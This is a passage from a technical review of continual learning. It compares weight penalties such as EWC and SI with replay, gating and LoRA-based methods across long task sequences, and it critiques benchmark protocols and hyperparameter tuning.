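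Accuracy falls in every row, partly because the tasks get smaller. On CIFAR-100, EWC scores 31.2 per cent on ten tasks, which is as many correct answers as it would give if it had fully learned 3.1 tasks and none of the others. Its 17.4 per cent on twenty tasks is equivalent to 3.5 tasks, and LwF's scores on birds are equivalent to 2.2, 3.0 and 3.9 tasks. A network that answered mostly with classes from its last few tasks would be expected to show this pattern, since smaller tasks contain fewer classes. Average accuracies can't confirm this explanation, because they don't show which tasks the correct answers came from.

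Many papers report accuracy averaged over all stages of training, including early stages when the model has few classes to choose from. EWC's average is 49.1 per cent on ten CIFAR-100 tasks and 31.0 per cent on twenty, well above its final accuracies.

Another common protocol trains on half the classes first and adds the rest in equal phases. For example, with five phases on CIFAR-100, *Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning via Incremental Representation* (2024) starts with 50 classes and adds ten at a time. *Self-Sustaining Representation Expansion for Non-Exemplar Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhu, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) lists these class-incremental accuracies in per cent, averaged over all stages. The LwF results use the version from *iCaRL*.

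| Dataset | Method | 5 phases | 10 phases | 20 phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | EWC | 24.5 | 21.2 | 15.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | LwF | 45.9 | 27.4 | 20.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | EWC | 18.8 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LwF | 29.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 |

LwF's average forgetting on CIFAR-100 rose from 44 points with five phases to 50 with ten and 55 with twenty. The results on equal tasks show the same trend, but at different levels. EWC, for example, averages 21.2 per cent with ten phases here and 49.1 per cent on ten equal tasks, although both use an 18-layer ResNet. Differences in protocol and tuning may explain this gap. Readers can therefore compare numbers within a row but not between papers.

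Zhu and colleagues also provide some evidence on the moving reference that LwF relies on. Their own system stores one average feature vector per class and uses distillation to preserve features. Its basic version takes the distillation targets from a network that changes from phase to phase. Taking them instead from a branch that maintains the old features raised average accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.6 points with five phases, 5.5 with ten and 7.5 with twenty, so the quality of the targets evidently mattered more in longer sequences.

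Methods that store old examples also lose accuracy with more phases, though some lose much less. In the CIFAR-100 comparison in *REDAR* (October 2026), iCaRL's accuracy falls from 60.3 per cent with two phases to 45.4 with ten. LUCIR, which also replays stored images, falls from 66.9 to 61.2. Joint training reaches 72.9.

Task difficulty can change results even when the number of tasks stays fixed. In *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Nguyen, Achille and colleagues (2019) drew 120 sequences of five two-class tasks from CIFAR-10 and another 120 from MNIST. They estimated each task's difficulty with a separate pretrained network and added up the estimates for each sequence. SI's final error correlated with total difficulty at 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.24 on MNIST, where most tasks are easy. A comparison between five and twenty tasks therefore needs a control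 for difficulty, such as joint training on the same tasks.

### Network size and task order

De Lange and colleagues tested whether larger networks, which have more free weights, retain more. They used Tiny ImageNet, divided into ten tasks of 20 classes. The test was task-incremental, so guessing would score 5 per cent. The small network had about 0.6 million weights, the base network 3.5 million and the wide one 9 million. The deep network had 6.6 million weights and 20 convolutional layers instead of six. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with average forgetting in points in brackets.

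| Method | Small | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 16.3 (34.8) | 21.3 (26.9) | 25.3 (24.2) | 20.8 (20.6) |
| EWC | 45.1 (0.9) | 42.4 (7.5) | 31.1 (17.1) | 29.1 (7.9) |
| SI | 23.9 (23.3) | 33.9 (15.8) | 33.9 (15.2) | 24.5 (12.2) |
| MAS | 40.6 (0.8) | 46.9 (1.6) | 45.1 (2.6) | 33.6 (0.9) |
| LwF | 44.1 (−0.4) | 41.9 (3.1) | 46.8 (1.2) | 32.3 (2.6) |
| Joint training | 57.0 | 55.7 | 57.3 | 51.0 |

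EWC was the best of the four methods on the small network and the worst on the wide one, where its forgetting was 17 points. A shortage of weights cannot explain this result, because the wide network had about 15 times as many weights as the small one. SI did poorly on the small network and better on the base and wide ones. Adding depth to the base network lowered every method's score, including joint training's. Testing on a single network could therefore produce almost any ranking of the methods.

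The way De Lange and colleagues set the penalty strength probably influenced these results. They started with a high value and halved it until accuracy on the new task came within 20 per cent of what plain training reached. They carried the lowered value over to later tasks, so the strength could fall during the sequence but never rise. This procedure needs no data from old tasks, and it protects plasticity but allows some forgetting. MAS was less sensitive to the setting than EWC or SI, which may explain its lead on the base network.

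Standard regularisation such as dropout also changed the ranking of the methods. On the base network, dropout raised SI's accuracy from 33.9 to 43.2 per cent, apparently by reducing overfitting. On the small network, it lowered LwF's accuracy from 44.1 to 31.6 per cent and raised its forgetting to 18 points, which is consistent with Oren and Wolf's explanation that dropout weakens distillation.

De Lange and colleagues ran the ten tasks in three orders (random, easy to hard, and hard to easy) and concluded that order made little difference overall, though some individual scores changed a lot. SI on the small network scored 23.9, 36.0 and 40.4 per cent in the three orders, and EWC on the base network scored 42.4, 34.1 and 41.8 per cent. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much of this variation came from the order. Nguyen and colleagues tested 120 orders of the same five CIFAR-10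 tasks and found only a weak effect. SI's error was slightly lower when neighbouring tasks were less alike, with a correlation of −0.25.

Random splits also make tasks unusually similar. De Lange and colleagues divided iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, into ten groups such as birds, insects and fungi. LwF's forgetting was 13.8 points there, compared with 3.1 on Tiny ImageNet with the base network. The networks differed too, but LwF's dependence on similar images across tasks probably explains part of the increase. Under EWC, SI and MAS, learning the fungi group, which had only five classes and 645 training images, lowered accuracy on all four groups learned before it.

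### How a shared output layer suppresses old classes

The near-total failure of weight penalties in class-incremental learning starts in the output layer. A softmax converts the output scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and for the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to class $j$'s score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = p_j - y_j ,$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose that a network has learned 0 and 1 and now sees a 2, and that its scores for 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 0, 0 and 0. The probabilities are about 0.71, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. The gradients are then 0.71, 0.10, −0.90 and 0.10, so a training step lowers the scores for 0, 1 and 3 and raises the score for 2.

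When the new task contains only 2s and 3s, images of 2 raise the score for 2 and lower the score for 3, and images of 3 do the reverse, so these two classes stay in balance. But every image in the new task lowers the scores for 0 and 1, and no image raises them. By the end of the task, the network rarely answers 0 or 1, even when it sees one. In task-incremental learning, van de Ven and Tolias activate only the current task's outputs, so training on 2s and 3s doesn't push down the scores for 0 and 1 in this way.

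A more accurate measure of curvature does not solve the problem, because the loss EWC uses to compute importances after the first task usually involves only the outputs for 0 and 1. Suppose an image of a 0 has a score of 5 for "0", and later training adds 10 to the scores for 2 and 3 on every image. The network then classifies the image as a 2 or a 3. The loss EWC used has not changed, because it did not include those outputs, so even a penalty with the full curvature matrix would be zero.

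Hsu and colleagues instead included all ten outputs from the start on split MNIST, but class-incremental accuracy was still only 19.8 per cent for EWC, 20.9 for SI and 20.0 for MAS. For EWC, this is probably because the network soon gives the absent digits a probability near zero. The curvature for those outputs is then near zero too, so the penalty barely protects what the network has learned about them.

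de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, argued in February 2026 that better curvature cannot fix the failure at all. They split the gradient from a new image into a part that helps the new task and a part that suppresses old outputs. The suppressing part differs from image to image, whereas the gradient of a weight penalty depends only on the current weights. The penalty can therefore offset the average suppression, but not the suppression caused by each image, and it acts only after the helpful and harmful parts have been added together.

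This argument does not hold for every penalty. The exact loss on old digits, computed with all outputs competing, also depends only on the weights, and adding it to the new loss would amount to joint training, which reaches 98 per cent on split MNIST. Differences between images should also largely average out over many small training steps. The argument is more convincing for penalties that a learner can build from the curvature at an old solution, because that curvature contains little or no information about how old and new classes compare.

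de Haan and colleagues tested such penalties on two split-MNIST tasks, using a network small enough for them to compute the full Fisher matrix. All methods started from the same weights and reached 90 per cent accuracy on the new task after the same number of steps. The full matrix protected the old task better than EWC's diagonal did. But with either penalty, as with plain training, the loss over all four digits fell at first and then rose again. Better curvature reduced forgetting without teaching the network to choose among all the classes.

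### Protecting activity instead of weights

The alternative that de Haan and colleagues propose stores the same importances and anchor as EWC but applies them separately to each image. For each neuron $k$, they compute a preservation signal

$$\gamma_k = \beta \sum_i \phi_i\, F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*),$$

where the sum runs over the neuron's incoming weights, $\phi_i$ is the activity arriving through weight $i$, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The signal is large only if the image activates inputs whose weights are important and have moved from their anchor.

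A learning signal pushes the neurons' activity towards the correct answer for the new image and must overcome the preservation signal where the two conflict. Once the activity settles, the weights change so that the network needs a smaller push next time. According to de Haan and colleagues, this filters out much of the suppression before it reaches the weights and recovers some of the interactions between weights that the diagonal leaves out.

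They compared the method with weight penalties and with DER++, which replays 200 stored examples. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, they froze a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained only the layers above it. The table gives accuracy in per cent over five runs.

| Method | MNIST, task | MNIST, class | CIFAR-10, task | CIFAR-10, class | Tiny ImageNet, task | Tiny ImageNet, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
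| Plain training | 98.1 | 19.3 | 95.5 | 19.6 | 28.0 | 3.8 |
| EWC | 97.2 | 19.8 | 95.5 | 20.9 | 34.2 | 4.6 |
| Online EWC | 99.2 | 20.2 | 95.9 | 21.2 | 35.5 | 4.8 |
| SI | 97.5 | 19.7 | 92.6 | 19.8 | 35.5 | 4.7 |
| Control minimisation | 98.3 | 51.4 | 96.2 | 50.2 | 37.2 | 8.8 |
| DER++, 200 examples | 98.6 | 71.1 | 95.4 | 62.3 | 39.0 | 10.5 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 92.2 | 82.0 | 60.0 |

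On CIFAR-10, joint training on the frozen network's features reached 92 per cent, while EWC and SI stayed near 20 per cent, so poor features do not cause the class-incremental failure. Under online EWC, the network almost always predicted one of the latest task's classes. With control minimisation, it confused old and new classes in both directions, which suggests that the bias towards recent classes had weakened.

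Control minimisation more than doubled the class-incremental scores of the weight penalties on the two ten-class datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it reached 8.8 per cent, compared with 60.0 for joint training. It also takes more computation because the network has to settle before every weight update, and de Haan and colleagues say that it does not scale well to larger networks. The stored importance values still become outdated as the weights change.

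Removing the shared output layer does not entirely remove the bias towards recent classes. Rypeść and colleagues classified each image by comparing its features with a stored mean and covariance matrix for each class. They found that features from later tasks varied along more dimensions than those from earlier tasks. Inverting the covariance matrices then exaggerated the distance to early classes, so the classifier still favoured recent ones.

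Rypeść and colleagues' method keeps the features spread over all dimensions and updates the stored statistics after each task, using only the new task's images. Its accuracy was 46.1 per cent on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks and 37.8 per cent with twenty, compared with 32.8 and 17.4 per cent for LwF. When they stopped updating the stored means, accuracy on ten tasks fell to 24.6 per cent.

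## Results on longer sequences of images, control tasks and text

Split benchmarks rarely go past twenty tasks, so researchers test longer sequences on shuffled digits, computer-generated shapes, simulated robots and collections of text datasets. Penalties usually beat plain training on these, but after a hundred tasks the same penalty can retain nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending largely on whether the network is told which task it is being given.

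### A hundred permutations of MNIST

In *Alleviating Catastrophic Forgetting Using Context-Dependent Gating and Synaptic Stabilization*, Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018) trained a network on 100 permuted-MNIST tasks, ten times as many as Zenke and colleagues used to test SI. The network had two hidden layers of 2,000 units, about 5.6 million weights, and used the same ten outputs for every task. EWC and SI both kept a single anchor and a plain sum of importances. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the tasks seen so far.

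| Method | After 10 tasks | After 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 52.5 | 19.1 |
| EWC | 95.3 | 70.8 |
| SI | 97.0 | 82.3 |

The same network reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on a single permutation. EWC trailed SI by 1.7 points after ten tasks and by 11.5 points after a hundred.

Masse and colleagues chose each method's penalty strength to give the highest average over all 100 tasks, so the decline does not come from using a strength that suited only a short sequence. Strengths chosen for ten tasks might have given slightly higher ten-task figures. A learner in real use could not choose the strength this way because it would first have to go through the whole sequence several times.

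Although the averages fell, the total amount retained kept growing. Guessing scores 10 per cent, so an average of 82.3 per cent is equivalent to perfect answers on about 80 tasks and guesses on the other 20. In a separately tuned run of 500 tasks, SI ended at 54.9 per cent, equivalent to perfect answers on about 250 tasks and guesses on the rest. By contrast, EWC gained almost nothing after the twentieth of MEAL's kitchens. Permuted MNIST is probably easier because each shuffle mostly needs its own first-layer weights, and this network had 1.6 million weights in that layer.

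Some of the shortfall in accuracy comes from tasks that the network never learned well. For each new permutation, Masse and colleagues measured how far the weights moved under SI and how accurate the network became. During the first several tasks, the weights moved far and accuracy was high. As importance accumulated, the weights moved less and the network learned each new permutation less well.

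### Gating different units for each task

To reduce this build-up, Masse and colleagues added context-dependent gating. They gave each task its own fixed, random selection of 80 per cent of the hidden units, which they switched off during both training and testing on that task.

A weight between the two hidden layers has an effect only if the units at both ends are active, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, of tasks. Over 100 tasks, the penalty on such a weight therefore adds up importance from about four tasks instead of all 100. A weight between the pixels and the first hidden layer takes part in about 20 tasks, because gating affects only one end of it.

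The measurements are consistent with this account, though the effect on importance was smaller than expected from the number of tasks. After 100 tasks with SI, the average importance in the first layer of weights was 0.22 with gating and 0.79 without it. In the second layer, it was 0.026 with gating and 0.076 without. While the network learned the hundredth task, the second layer's weights moved a total distance of 8.5 with gating and 1.3 without it. Most of the extra movement was in low-importance weights.

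Zenke and colleagues had also found tasks competing in the second layer. In their unpenalised network, the weight importances for different permutations were uncorrelated in the first layer but correlated in the second hidden layer. They considered this correlation the likely cause of forgetting.

Gating alone does not prevent forgetting over a long sequence of tasks. It reached 97.1 per cent accuracy after ten permutations, about the same as SI, but only 61.4 per cent after a hundred, which is worse than EWC. Each weight that the first task uses between the hidden layers is shared with an average of 0.4 later tasks in a sequence of ten, and with four in a sequence of a hundred. Without a penalty, nothing stops those tasks from overwriting it.

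*Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* found the same weakness in much shorter sequences. With 90 per cent of units switched off, two tasks shared only about 1.5 units on average, yet training on later tasks still badly damaged performance on earlier ones. Gating so many units also left each task with too few to learn well.

Gating combined with either penalty reached 95.4 per cent after 100 permutations. With SI, it still reached 90.7 per cent after 500. But gating requires the name of the task at test time, and ordinary EWC and SI had done without it. Masse and colleagues also tested two simpler ways of using that information, which help to show how much it was worth. These are the average accuracies in per cent after 100 tasks:

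| Use of the task's name | EWC | SI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 82.3 |
| Extra input signal | 87.3 | 89.6 |
| Extra input signal, five separate subnetworks | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Gating | 95.4 | 95.4 |

An input signal that names the task, without any gating, provided two thirds of EWC's total improvement and more than half of SI's.

### Replay over the same hundred tasks

van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020), in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, drew attention to this difference in test conditions and ran 100 permutations without naming the task. Among the established methods, SI did best. LwF did badly, because the pixels of newly shuffled images are unrelated to those of the old ones.

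Ordinary generative replay, which had far outperformed the penalties on class-incremental split MNIST, stayed ahead of SI for the first ten permutations, but its accuracy fell rapidly after about fifteen. Van de Ven and colleagues suspected that the generated images had become too poor to be useful.

They then built the generator into the classifier through feedback connections, made it produce examples of a chosen class, and used a different subset of its units for each task. They also labelled each generated image with the old network's full set of probabilities instead of its single best answer. Because only the generator used task-specific subsets of units, the classifier still did not need to be told which task it was doing.

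With these changes, replay was more accurate than SI after 100 tasks. Adding SI to replay raised accuracy to 90.4 per cent. Each training step used a fixed number of generated images, so the computation per step did not grow with the number of tasks.

### A hundred tasks from ImageNet

In permuted MNIST, each output stands for the same digit in every task. Masse and colleagues also divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 100 tasks of ten, using images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. In one version, every class had its own output and the network used only the current task's ten. In the other, all tasks shared ten outputs, so each output stood for a different class in every task. The table gives average accuracy in per cent after the hundredth task.

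| Method | Separate outputs | Shared outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 36.7 | 10.5 |
| SI | 51.1 | 12.3 |
| EWC | 54.9 | 11.6 |
| SI with gating | | 50.7 |
| EWC with gating | | 52.4 |

Networks trained from scratch on a single task each averaged 56.5 per cent accuracy. Over the sequence of 100 tasks, EWC with separate outputs therefore recovered 92 per cent of the accuracy that plain training had lost, so a diagonal penalty can evidently still work on a long sequence.

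The conditions were favourable, though, because the convolutional layers had already been trained on CIFAR images and stayed frozen, so only the later layers could forget. The 56.5 per cent reference also does not benefit from earlier tasks, and joint training might have scored higher.

When the tasks shared outputs and the network received no task label, the accuracy of both EWC and SI stayed close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Adding an input signal that identified the task raised accuracy to 44.4 per cent for EWC and 42.7 per cent for SI. EWC scored higher than SI on most of these ImageNet tests but lower on permuted MNIST, so neither is generally better on long sequences.

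### Five hundred tasks of generated shapes

Class-incremental learning becomes harder with every task, because each task adds more classes to choose from. For *Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning*, Dziadzio, Yıldız and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that can generate an almost unlimited number of simple two-dimensional shapes. Their test had 500 tasks, each with ten new shapes in 625 combinations of size, orientation and position. By the end, the network had to choose among 5,000 classes.

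An 18-layer ResNet deteriorated rapidly after only ten tasks, whether it was trained with EWC, SI or LwF. A network that recognises only the latest ten shapes scores 10 per cent after ten tasks, 1 per cent after a hundred and 0.2 per cent after five hundred, so the later tasks could show little more about the three methods. Penalties already fail this kind of test on split MNIST, which has only five tasks. The result therefore confirms that failure on new images but does not isolate an effect of sequence length.

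The effect of length is clearer with replay. When replay could store 20,000 images, its accuracy stayed high for longer but began to fall after a few dozen tasks. After 500 tasks, the store could hold only about four images of each shape. Accuracy dropped considerably even though Dziadzio and colleagues gave replay twice as much computation as the other methods.

Pretraining did not solve the problem either. Learning to Prompt leaves a large pretrained image model mostly unchanged and trains small extra inputs for new tasks. On these generated shapes, its accuracy was below 60 per cent even on the first task and fell rapidly over the next 99 tasks. Features learned from ordinary photographs were apparently a poor match for the shapes.

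The method that Dziadzio and colleagues proposed did much better. It learns to undo each shape's rotation, scaling and shift, then compares the result with one stored reference image for each class. However, it was trained with the exact size, position and orientation of every shape, as well as the reference images. The penalty methods had none of this information, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well they work with the data they normally receive.

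### Ten robot tasks, learned twice

In *Continual World*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) tested penalties on a simulated robot arm. The arm learns ten tasks, such as hammering, closing a tap and putting an object on a shelf, with a million training steps for each. The 20-task version repeats these ten in the same order. Every task, including each repeat, has its own output head. EWC and MAS use a single anchor with a plain sum of importances.

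The table gives the average success rate over all tasks at the end of training, where 1 is perfect. Forward transfer again measures learning speed, and negative values mean slower learning than when training from scratch. PackNet reserves a subset of weights for each task and freezes it after training on that task.

| Method | Success, 10 tasks | Success, 20 tasks | Forward transfer, 10 tasks | Forward transfer, 20 tasks |
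|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Equal importances | 0.48 | 0.43 | −0.57 | −0.71 |
| MAS | 0.59 | 0.51 | −0.35 | −0.52 |
| EWC | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Average forgetting was 0.03 or less for all three penalties, compared with more than 0.7 for plain training. Agents trained with the penalties lost accuracy mainly because they did not learn the tasks well enough to begin with. Despite EWC's low average, its success rate on the first task fell by 0.38 over 20 tasks, while no other task lost more than 0.09.

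With EWC, forward transfer fell from about 0.02 on the first ten tasks to −0.39 on the second pass, even though the agents had seen every task before. It also fell with plain training, from 0.32 to 0.08, so something other than the penalty slowed learning too. One possible cause is that the agent discards its recent experience at every change of task and begins by exploring at random. Wołczyk and colleagues found that this reduced transfer even between two copies of the same task.

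Changing the order of the tasks had a larger effect than repeating them. In two other random orders of the same ten tasks, with unchanged settings, EWC's success rate fell from 0.66 to 0.46 and 0.48. Forgetting stayed at 0.05 or below, but forward transfer dropped to −0.45 and −0.54. PackNet's success rate stayed above 0.8 in all three orders.

Several features of the experiment make it hard to compare with image classification. The learning algorithm trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate how good they are. Wołczyk and colleagues penalised only the first, because applying EWC to the critic as well made performance much worse. Replay did surprisingly badly, with a success rate of 0.12 over 20 tasks even when it stored all past experience. They suspect this is because replay also forces the critic to retain what it learned on old tasks.

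*Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) adds that the original robot environments had faulty reward functions, which a later version fixed. Absolute scores may therefore differ in experiments that use the newer version.

### Four and fifteen text datasets

Language models start from extensive pretraining, which might make them less prone to forgetting. In *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested such models on one sequence of four text-classification datasets and another of fifteen. The tasks include sorting news by topic, judging reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the longer sequence, each task had 1,000 training examples.

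The experiments used T5-large, a pretrained text model. The table gives average accuracy in per cent after the last task, over three task orders for each sequence. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two small trainable matrices to some of the model's large weight matrices.

| Method | 4 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training of all weights | 28.5 | 7.4 |
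| EWC | 50.3 | 45.1 |
| LwF | 52.3 | 46.9 |
| Replay | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| New LoRA matrices for each task | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| Joint training | 80.0 | 76.5 |

Pretraining alone did not prevent forgetting. After fifteen tasks, plain training scored 7.4 per cent, roughly what a model would score if it did well on only the last task and gave unusable answers to the others. EWC retained far more, with 63 per cent of joint training's accuracy on four tasks and 59 per cent on fifteen. The decline is small, but it is hard to say whether pretraining slowed it, because there was no comparison with a model that had not been pretrained. The longer sequence also contains different datasets, including many with only two or three possible answers.

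Adding new LoRA matrices for each task, without a penalty, scored 16 points higher than EWC on both sequences. Restricting which weights could change evidently worked better than penalising changes. Training a single pair of matrices on every task did much worse, scoring 43.7 per cent after four tasks and 1.6 per cent after fifteen, so the good results depended on giving each task its own matrices.

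O-LoRA, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed, also uses separate matrices and freezes the old ones. If $A_t$ is the first of the new pair, its penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{i<t} \lVert A_i^\top A_t \rVert^2 ,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The penalty is zero if the new matrix's directions are all at right angles to those of earlier tasks. It therefore discourages overlap between tasks without having to estimate any importances. O-LoRA's prompts list the possible answers, which gives the model a strong hint about the task even though it does not receive the task's name.

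The EWC result needs some caution because it is unclear which weights the penalty covered. Wang and colleagues describe EWC as fine-tuning the whole model, but also state that all their baselines except the prompt-based ones use LoRA.

They also measured how such training affects a model's general knowledge. A version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions scored 37.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. After training on the shorter text sequence with one pair of LoRA matrices and no penalty, it scored 23.3 per cent, about the level of guessing. With O-LoRA, it scored 33.6 per cent.

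### Protecting a language model's pretraining

EWC needs parameter importances from pretraining to protect what a model learned then, but the original data are often unavailable. In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) instead computed the empirical Fisher on MMLU's English questions and answers, and anchored the penalty at the pretrained weights. They then trained all the weights of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma2 model to predict Lithuanian web text.

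This sequence has only two tasks, the original pretraining and then training on Lithuanian web text. The model's average score on seven English tests of knowledge and reasoning fell significantly without EWC, and it did better on all seven with EWC. It also kept its ability to solve school mathematics problems, which the Lithuanian text did little to maintain, when $\lambda$ was above about a million.

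The model also did better with EWC than without it on five of the seven tests translated into Lithuanian. Šliogeris and colleagues suggest that EWC preserved general knowledge that the model could then use in Lithuanian. At the largest penalty strength they tried, $10^{12}$, the scores were close to those of the original model, which suggests that training had barely changed the model. Its Lithuanian answers had already begun to get worse at high strengths.

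The importances were calculated from MMLU questions, which may not represent everything in the pretraining data. MMLU was also one of the seven tests, so the MMLU result partly measures how well EWC protected the questions it had used. The experiment had only one training run for each of the six values of $\lambda$ and didn't compare EWC with any other continual-learning method. It also covered only two tasks, so it can't show what happens as importances from further languages or subjects accumulate.

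*Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also estimates Fisher information from a sample that represents the abilities a model should keep, but uses it to choose new training texts instead of penalising weight changes. For each candidate text, it measures how much the gradient overlaps with directions to which the model is sensitive and how much it uses less constrained directions. This could reduce interference before training begins, but it still depends on how well the sample represents those abilities.

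### Losing the ability to learn without a penalty

The penalty may not be the only reason a network with EWC or SI learns its hundredth task poorly. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that networks trained on thousands of tasks can lose plasticity even without a penalty. Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting because it lowers performance on new tasks.

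Dohare and colleagues trained a network on a long sequence of ImageNet tasks, each of which was to distinguish between two classes. They tested it only on the current pair, and the pairs did not become harder over time. The network's accuracy was as high as 88 per cent on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it had fallen close to or below that of a linear model, whatever the learning rate.

A second experiment shows that the loss can begin much earlier. An 18-layer ResNet learned CIFAR-100 with five classes added at each stage, and all the old training data remained available so that forgetting would not affect the result. At first, the network was more accurate than one trained from scratch on the same classes, but it began to fall behind after 40 classes and was 5 per cent less accurate with all 100.

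In these networks, many units had become almost inactive, and the rest provided less varied information. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If this happens for every image, the gradients of its incoming weights are zero and the unit cannot learn. EWC would also give those weights zero importance and leave them unprotected, so a count of unprotected weights can overstate how much a network can still learn.

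Dohare and colleagues added a different kind of penalty, which pulls all weights towards zero, and the network continued to improve over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. Small weights seem to preserve plasticity. In *Continual World*, a penalty that pulled all weights equally towards their previous values made learning much slower, since such a penalty preserves the old solution at the expense of new learning.

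They also proposed continual backpropagation, which regularly gives new random weights to a small proportion of little-used units. This maintained plasticity in all their main experiments. These experiments did not test retention, however, and a unit that matters only to an old task might look little used while the network trains on something else.

Plasticity loss may also explain some of the poorer learning of later tasks under SI in the results on 100 permutations. Masse and colleagues attributed it to accumulated importance, and the shrinking weight changes support that explanation. But they trained with Adam and dropout, both of which Dohare and colleagues found could worsen plasticity loss. Separating the two causes requires training an unpenalised network on the same sequence and comparing both networks' accuracy on each new task and retention of the old ones. *Continual World* provides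 such a comparison over 20 robot tasks. Between the first and second passes, forward transfer fell by 0.24 without a penalty and by about 0.40 with EWC, which suggests that the penalty added to a decline that would have happened anyway.

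## Why short sequences can overstate a method's value

A loss too small to notice over five tasks can ruin a network's performance over a hundred. As an illustration, suppose that each later task removes 1 per cent of what remains of an earlier task's score. After $T$ tasks, the average share that the tasks have kept is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} 0.99^{\,T-j} = \frac{1-0.99^T}{0.01\,T}.$$

If a method loses 1 per cent of its remaining performance on each earlier task every time it learns a new one, its average retention across all tasks is 98 per cent after 5 tasks, 96 per cent after 10 and 63 per cent after 100. A method that lost only 0.1 per cent each time would average 99.8 per cent after 5 tasks, a lead of less than 2 points that differences between runs could easily hide. After 100 tasks, it would average 95 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the first method.

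Real networks do not necessarily lose a steady share. The next table compares this pattern with two other invented patterns. A score of 100% is what the network would reach if it learned every task fully and lost nothing, and 0% is the level of guessing.

| Pattern | Average, 5 tasks | Average, 10 tasks | Average, 100 tasks | First task, after 100 | Latest task, after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
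| Each later task removes 1% | 98 | 96 | 63 | 37 | 100 |
| Each loss is a tenth smaller than the last | 98 | 97 | 91 | 90 | 100 |
| No loss, but no learning after task 20 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 0 |

A ten-task average would not distinguish these cases. Forgetting under the STABLE optimiser levelled off much as in the second row, while EWC on MEAL's hundred kitchens came closer to the third. Methods that do equally well on short sequences can therefore perform very differently on long ones, and several common features of short tests make good results more likely.

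One reason short sequences can overstate a method's value is that recent tasks make up much of the average. Suppose a network retains each task perfectly through the next two tasks and then loses it completely. From the third task on, it retains exactly three tasks, so its average retention is 60 per cent after five tasks, 30 per cent after ten and 3 per cent after a hundred.

Short sequences are also easier because they leave the network with spare capacity. In the linear network that Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested, EWC beat plain training until the number of patterns approached the number of weights, then fell behind. A large network trained on five easy tasks never gets near that point. Separate heads for each task remove another difficulty, because the network never has to choose between old and new classes.

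### Tuning on the scored sequence

Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ by training on the whole sequence with each candidate value and keeping the one with the best final score on held-out data. *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (2024) calls this end-of-training selection. Van de Ven and Tolias concede that such searches, including their own, use data from every task, which breaks the rule that a continual learner visits each task once, in order. The thesis *Continual Learning* (2020) calls this mistake "the bias of the future" and recommends testing a method on a different sequence from the one used to design it.

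Tuning the regularisation strength in hindsight also ties the result to one sequence length. A plain sum of importances grows with every task, so the search finds the strength that balances retention and plasticity only for the length it was run on. *Class-incremental learning* (2020) makes this objection and instead chooses settings for each task using only that task's data.

In *Cross-User Adaptation for sEMG Gesture Recognition via Continual Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise 12 hand gestures from the electrical activity of forearm muscles, treating each of 27 people as a new task. Values of $\lambda$ tuned on six people did not carry over to all 27. If $\lambda$ was too high, the network stopped learning but its accuracy still looked good, probably because everyone made the same gestures, so what it had learned from the first few people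 partly worked for the rest.

To detect networks that had stopped learning new tasks, Ramakrishnan and colleagues checked training accuracy on the last ten people and counted a network as frozen if it was below 60 per cent. The largest $\lambda$ that avoided freezing over the full sequence was 30. With that setting, final accuracy on one type of recurrent network was 64.1 per cent for EWC, compared with 64.4 for plain training and 76.3 for replay. On another type, it was 68.1 per cent for EWC, 62.7 for plain training and 75.7 for replay. They needed all 27 people to find the limit on $\lambda$, so even these modest EWC results relied on hindsight.

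How the data is divided into tasks also matters. *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning* (2025) trained a model on a database of facts that link pairs of entities. Forgetting was lowest at $\lambda = 10$, the highest value tested, when each task contained particular kinds of relation, but at $\lambda = 0.1$ when the same facts were assigned to tasks at random. Splitting a dataset into more tasks changes what each task contains as well as the number of tasks, so there is no reason to expect the $\lambda$ chosen for a shorter sequence to suit the longer one.

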